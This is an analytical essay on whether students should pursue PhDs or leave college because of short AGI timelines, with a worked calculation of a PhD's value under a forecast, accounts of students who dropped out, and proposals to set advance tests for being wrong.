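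In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), an adviser at 80,000 Hours tried to estimate how much value a career would lose if a PhD delayed it by six years. Forecasters on one Metaculus question saw a 9% chance that AGI already existed by the site's definition, and a 41% chance that it would arrive more than six years later. Excluding the 9%, the delay would leave 41/91, or 45%, of the career's value, so it would be worthwhile if it slightly more than doubled the person's impact. The adviser thought this overstated the loss, because a doctoral student is more like a junior researcher than a pupil. One student, Collin Burns, had co-written a notable paper in his second year.

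The adviser's calculation treats a career as fully valuable even if it begins a week before AGI. Counting the years of work before AGI gives a better comparison. Suppose a student could start either a five-year PhD or a research job in January 2027. She has the same forecast as the researcher who was choosing between two agendas, with a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 and 50% by the end of 2033. On this forecast, the chance of AGI arriving before she finishes the PhD is about one in three.

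If only work done before AGI counts, the job gives her an average of 9.0 years of it over a 40-year career, 4.2 of them before the end of 2031 and 4.8 afterwards. The PhD gives her

value = 4.2 × c + 4.8 × k

Here c is the useful work she does during the degree, as a share of what she would have done in the job, and k is how much more she achieves each year afterwards than if she had taken the job. The table shows the result in years of job-equivalent work, and values above 9.0 favour the PhD.

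| Useful work during the PhD | Afterwards 1.2 times as productive | 1.5 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 7.2 | 9.6 |
| Half as much as in the job | 7.9 | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| 80% as much | 9.1 | 10.6 | 13.0 |

A student who spends a five-year degree on coursework and an unrelated thesis must become almost twice as productive to make up for the lost time. If she works on AI safety throughout, at 80% of the pace she would manage in a job, she needs to become only about a fifth more productive. Her supervisor and topic can therefore matter more than a change of several years in the forecast.

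Almost all of the PhD's value comes from scenarios in which AGI arrives late. In the middle case, the student does half as much useful work during the PhD as she would have done without it, and 1.5 times as much afterwards. If AGI arrives at the end of 2029, she has done a year and a half of useful work instead of three. If it arrives at the end of 2041, she has done 17.5 years' worth instead of 15. On average, she does slightly more with the PhD. To break even, the degree has to make her 1.4 times as productive afterwards, or 1.9 times if she accepts the leverage argument and counts work before 2032 double.

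*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that a PhD student who comes to think AGI is close can also leave for a more influential job, though this may annoy her supervisor and make that supervisor warier of the next safety researcher who applies. Being able to leave makes starting a PhD less risky, provided she notices in time that AGI is close. For a student who believes the AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, the table is nearly irrelevant, because on either path she has about a year before AI is better at research than she is. The more relevant question for her is where she would be most useful in that year.

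The adviser's main claim was that the decision doesn't depend much on timelines. A commenter with short timelines reasonably objected that as AGI gets closer, fewer people should do PhDs, and those who do should have stronger personal reasons. The adviser replied that people would choose badly if they started from the ideal number of doctoral students, and that individuals differ so much that fit usually matters most. The worked example supports both of them, because fit affects the answer more than timelines do, but a PhD could well be the wrong choice now for someone who was a borderline candidate in 2020.

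### Students who left, and students who stayed

The fullest account of undergraduate life under short timelines is *College life with short AGI timelines*, by a recent Harvard graduate. The graduate's median estimate of the time until AGI fell from 20 years to three during the degree and has since risen to five. The graduate reasoned that for someone who expects a career of less than a decade, each demanding course takes up whole percentage points of it. The graduate therefore designed a special major to avoid such courses and spent the time on safety research, but now regrets having skipped some statistics. The graduate stayed in college because, as an international student, they needed a degree to remain in the United States.

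By this account, around ten students in Boston dropped out or took leave because of AGI over three years. When friends asked whether to join them, the graduate asked, "Drop out to do what?" The graduate thought a full-time job in AI safety was a good reason to leave, but studying alone while looking for work was not, because a student can keep applying while enrolled and avoid a gap in her CV.

Other cases show how mixed the reasons are:

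- A commenter under *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, who had taken the problem seriously for about a year, announced a departure from Stanford, citing short timelines and "something that looks like a plan".
- In *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, a student in Atlanta who had finished one year of college listed short timelines beside poor teaching, a lack of time and the distance from Berkeley and Washington. The reasons to stay included immaturity. The student called their own belief in short timelines "pretty unprincipled" and planned to decide by 2027.
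- The writer of *How do I plan my life*, due to graduate in 2028, cited dates from Manifold and Metaculus. This student was worried about finding a programming job, not about making AI safe.

Only the Stanford student had firmly decided to leave, and the Boston figure is one person's estimate. People who finished their degrees had less reason to write about their choice, so these accounts can't show how common leaving is. But some students have treated a forecast as a reason to leave, and at least one of them hadn't yet examined the forecast closely.

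### Who pays if the date is wrong

80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. If the bet fails, a 23-year-old without a degree will have a harder time recovering than the organisation, which can revise its website. A commenter advised the student in Atlanta to treat the degree as insurance in case AGI arrives late, and to switch to an easier subject instead of leaving. Someone who had left college to work on AI safety later warned on the EA Forum that credentials mattered in that field too. The writer said organisations feared looking unserious if they hired people without credentials, even people whose work they already knew. The writer called this evidence weak, but it conflicts with the claim that the field ignores degrees.

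*Consider chilling out in 2028* reports that some people in the community say there is no point in saving for retirement. Short timelines alone don't justify that conclusion. Savings would be worthless if everyone died and unnecessary if everything became nearly free, but people would badly need them in an Epoch AI model that Todd describes, in which wages rise tenfold after full AGI and crash years later. Borrowing because of short timelines is worse than not saving, since the debt will still be due if the forecast is wrong. Moving to Berkeley is easier to reverse, and a doctoral student can try it first by visiting a research group there for a few months.

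Young people may also be giving up the most for the least effect. *thoughts on the eve of agi* (2025), written at the start of a career, expresses strong doubt about being able to contribute to alignment within six years, and concludes from conversations and a report on hiring that the field was not short of junior talent. In *Advice to the New College Student in the AI Era* (2026), Krishnamurthi, a computing professor who uses AI agents intensively, makes a related case for staying in college. He observes that the people who enjoy these agents most already know a subject well enough to spot bad results, and he tells students to leave college "as close to middle-aged as possible" in judgement. If experience makes AI useful, leaving early to race against AI could be a mistake even on a short timeline.

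Todd answers that the field needs much more than researchers. Organisations that 80,000 Hours surveyed reported shortages of people who can manage, hire, keep accounts and write for the public, and someone from an ordinary business may already have those skills. This is a good answer for a 35-year-old operations manager, but it helps a second-year student less. Todd doesn't urge students to leave college, even for a trade that AI will take longer to automate, unless they were already undecided.

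*Consider chilling out in 2028* blames years of alarm for burnout, deceit about what projects were for, and a habit of letting ends justify means. These are the personal observations of someone who joined the community in 2011 and admits to having behaved badly too. But they describe a real danger for anyone deciding whether to leave university, because fear makes it harder to judge whether one has a plan. Todd says that working on the problem makes him feel less stressed, and the Harvard graduate reports staying sane thanks to like-minded friends. Both had found useful work by then, so their experience may be little comfort to someone still looking.

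### How advice passes the belief on

Career advice based on short timelines spreads forecasts to people who didn't ask for them. In February 2026 Todd talked to forecasters in the San Francisco Bay Area and was shocked to hear some of those he most trusted give a 10% chance that the automation of AI research would begin that year. He repeated the figure on the podcast in May. The introduction to the episode attributes it to "leading AI researchers", who are a different group from the forecasters and have a different kind of authority. A listener who shortened her timeline after reading that introduction would be deferring to an adviser who was deferring to forecasters, while believing that the estimate came from AI researchers.

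Acting on the advice can strengthen the belief. A student who changes her degree because she expects AGI by 2030 spends less time with classmates who expect ordinary careers and more with people who share her forecast. If she later doubts the forecast, she has to consider that she may have given up her original degree for nothing, while her friends, job and reputation all depend on the cause. The student in Atlanta described the early part of this process. Over a year, as AI safety work took up more time, the student's effort in classes fell from about 65% of full effort to a planned 15%. The Harvard graduate's friends formed a group around making AGI go well and held one another to that goal.

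The evidence that this keeps people believing is thin. It consists of a few first-person accounts by people who chose to write them, and AI improved so fast in those years that many people with no such friends shortened their timelines too. Some evidence points the other way. The Harvard graduate built an education around an early date but later pushed back their median estimate by two years. Kokotajlo, who has staked far more on short timelines than any student, wrote in mid-2025 that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to see his timelines lengthen. People who expect a catastrophe also have a strong motive to believe in a reprieve. An oversubscribed training programme could test the idea by choosing at random among equally qualified applicants, then asking both those it accepted and those it rejected for their timelines a year later.

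### Fixing a date in advance

One way to guard against this kind of loyalty is to decide in advance what would count as being wrong. When 80,000 Hours announced its new strategy, untanglerfish asked it to promise publicly to return to its broader work if investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had said it was planning to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but it hadn't named any. In January 2026 it pushed back its own AI timeline, and nobody outside the organization could tell whether that counted as one of those signs.

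*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed something similar for the whole community in mid-2025. It said that if the situation in January 2028 felt "basically like it does today", people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. It compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if its price falls too far. It also suggested that the community's alarm might be like a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to keep rising but never gets higher.

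The first reply objected that 2028 was too early. The commenter said that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so they would learn almost nothing from an uneventful 2028. Another commenter predicted that both sides would feel vindicated. A third thought the date suited people who believed *AI 2027* or *Situational Awareness* represented the community's typical view.

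The student's forecast in the PhD example shows how strong the first objection is. In January 2027 she gives AGI a 19% chance of arriving within three years. If it hasn't arrived by January 2028, her estimate for the next three years rises to 20%, and if it still hasn't by January 2031, to 33%. She can feel more strongly each year that AGI is close without making a mistake, so the absence of AGI alone is a poor signal for her. She would do better to write down what she expects AI to be able to do by each date, as untanglerfish suggested, and what she will change if it can't.

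The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, so anyone who left a degree or turned down a PhD because of that forecast will know much more about whether it was right by January 2028. For them, 2028 is a better test than it was when the proposal appeared. The original condition will be harder to apply, because AI has already changed too much since mid-2025 for 2028 to feel "basically like" the day the proposal was written, and the author never settled what that phrase meant.
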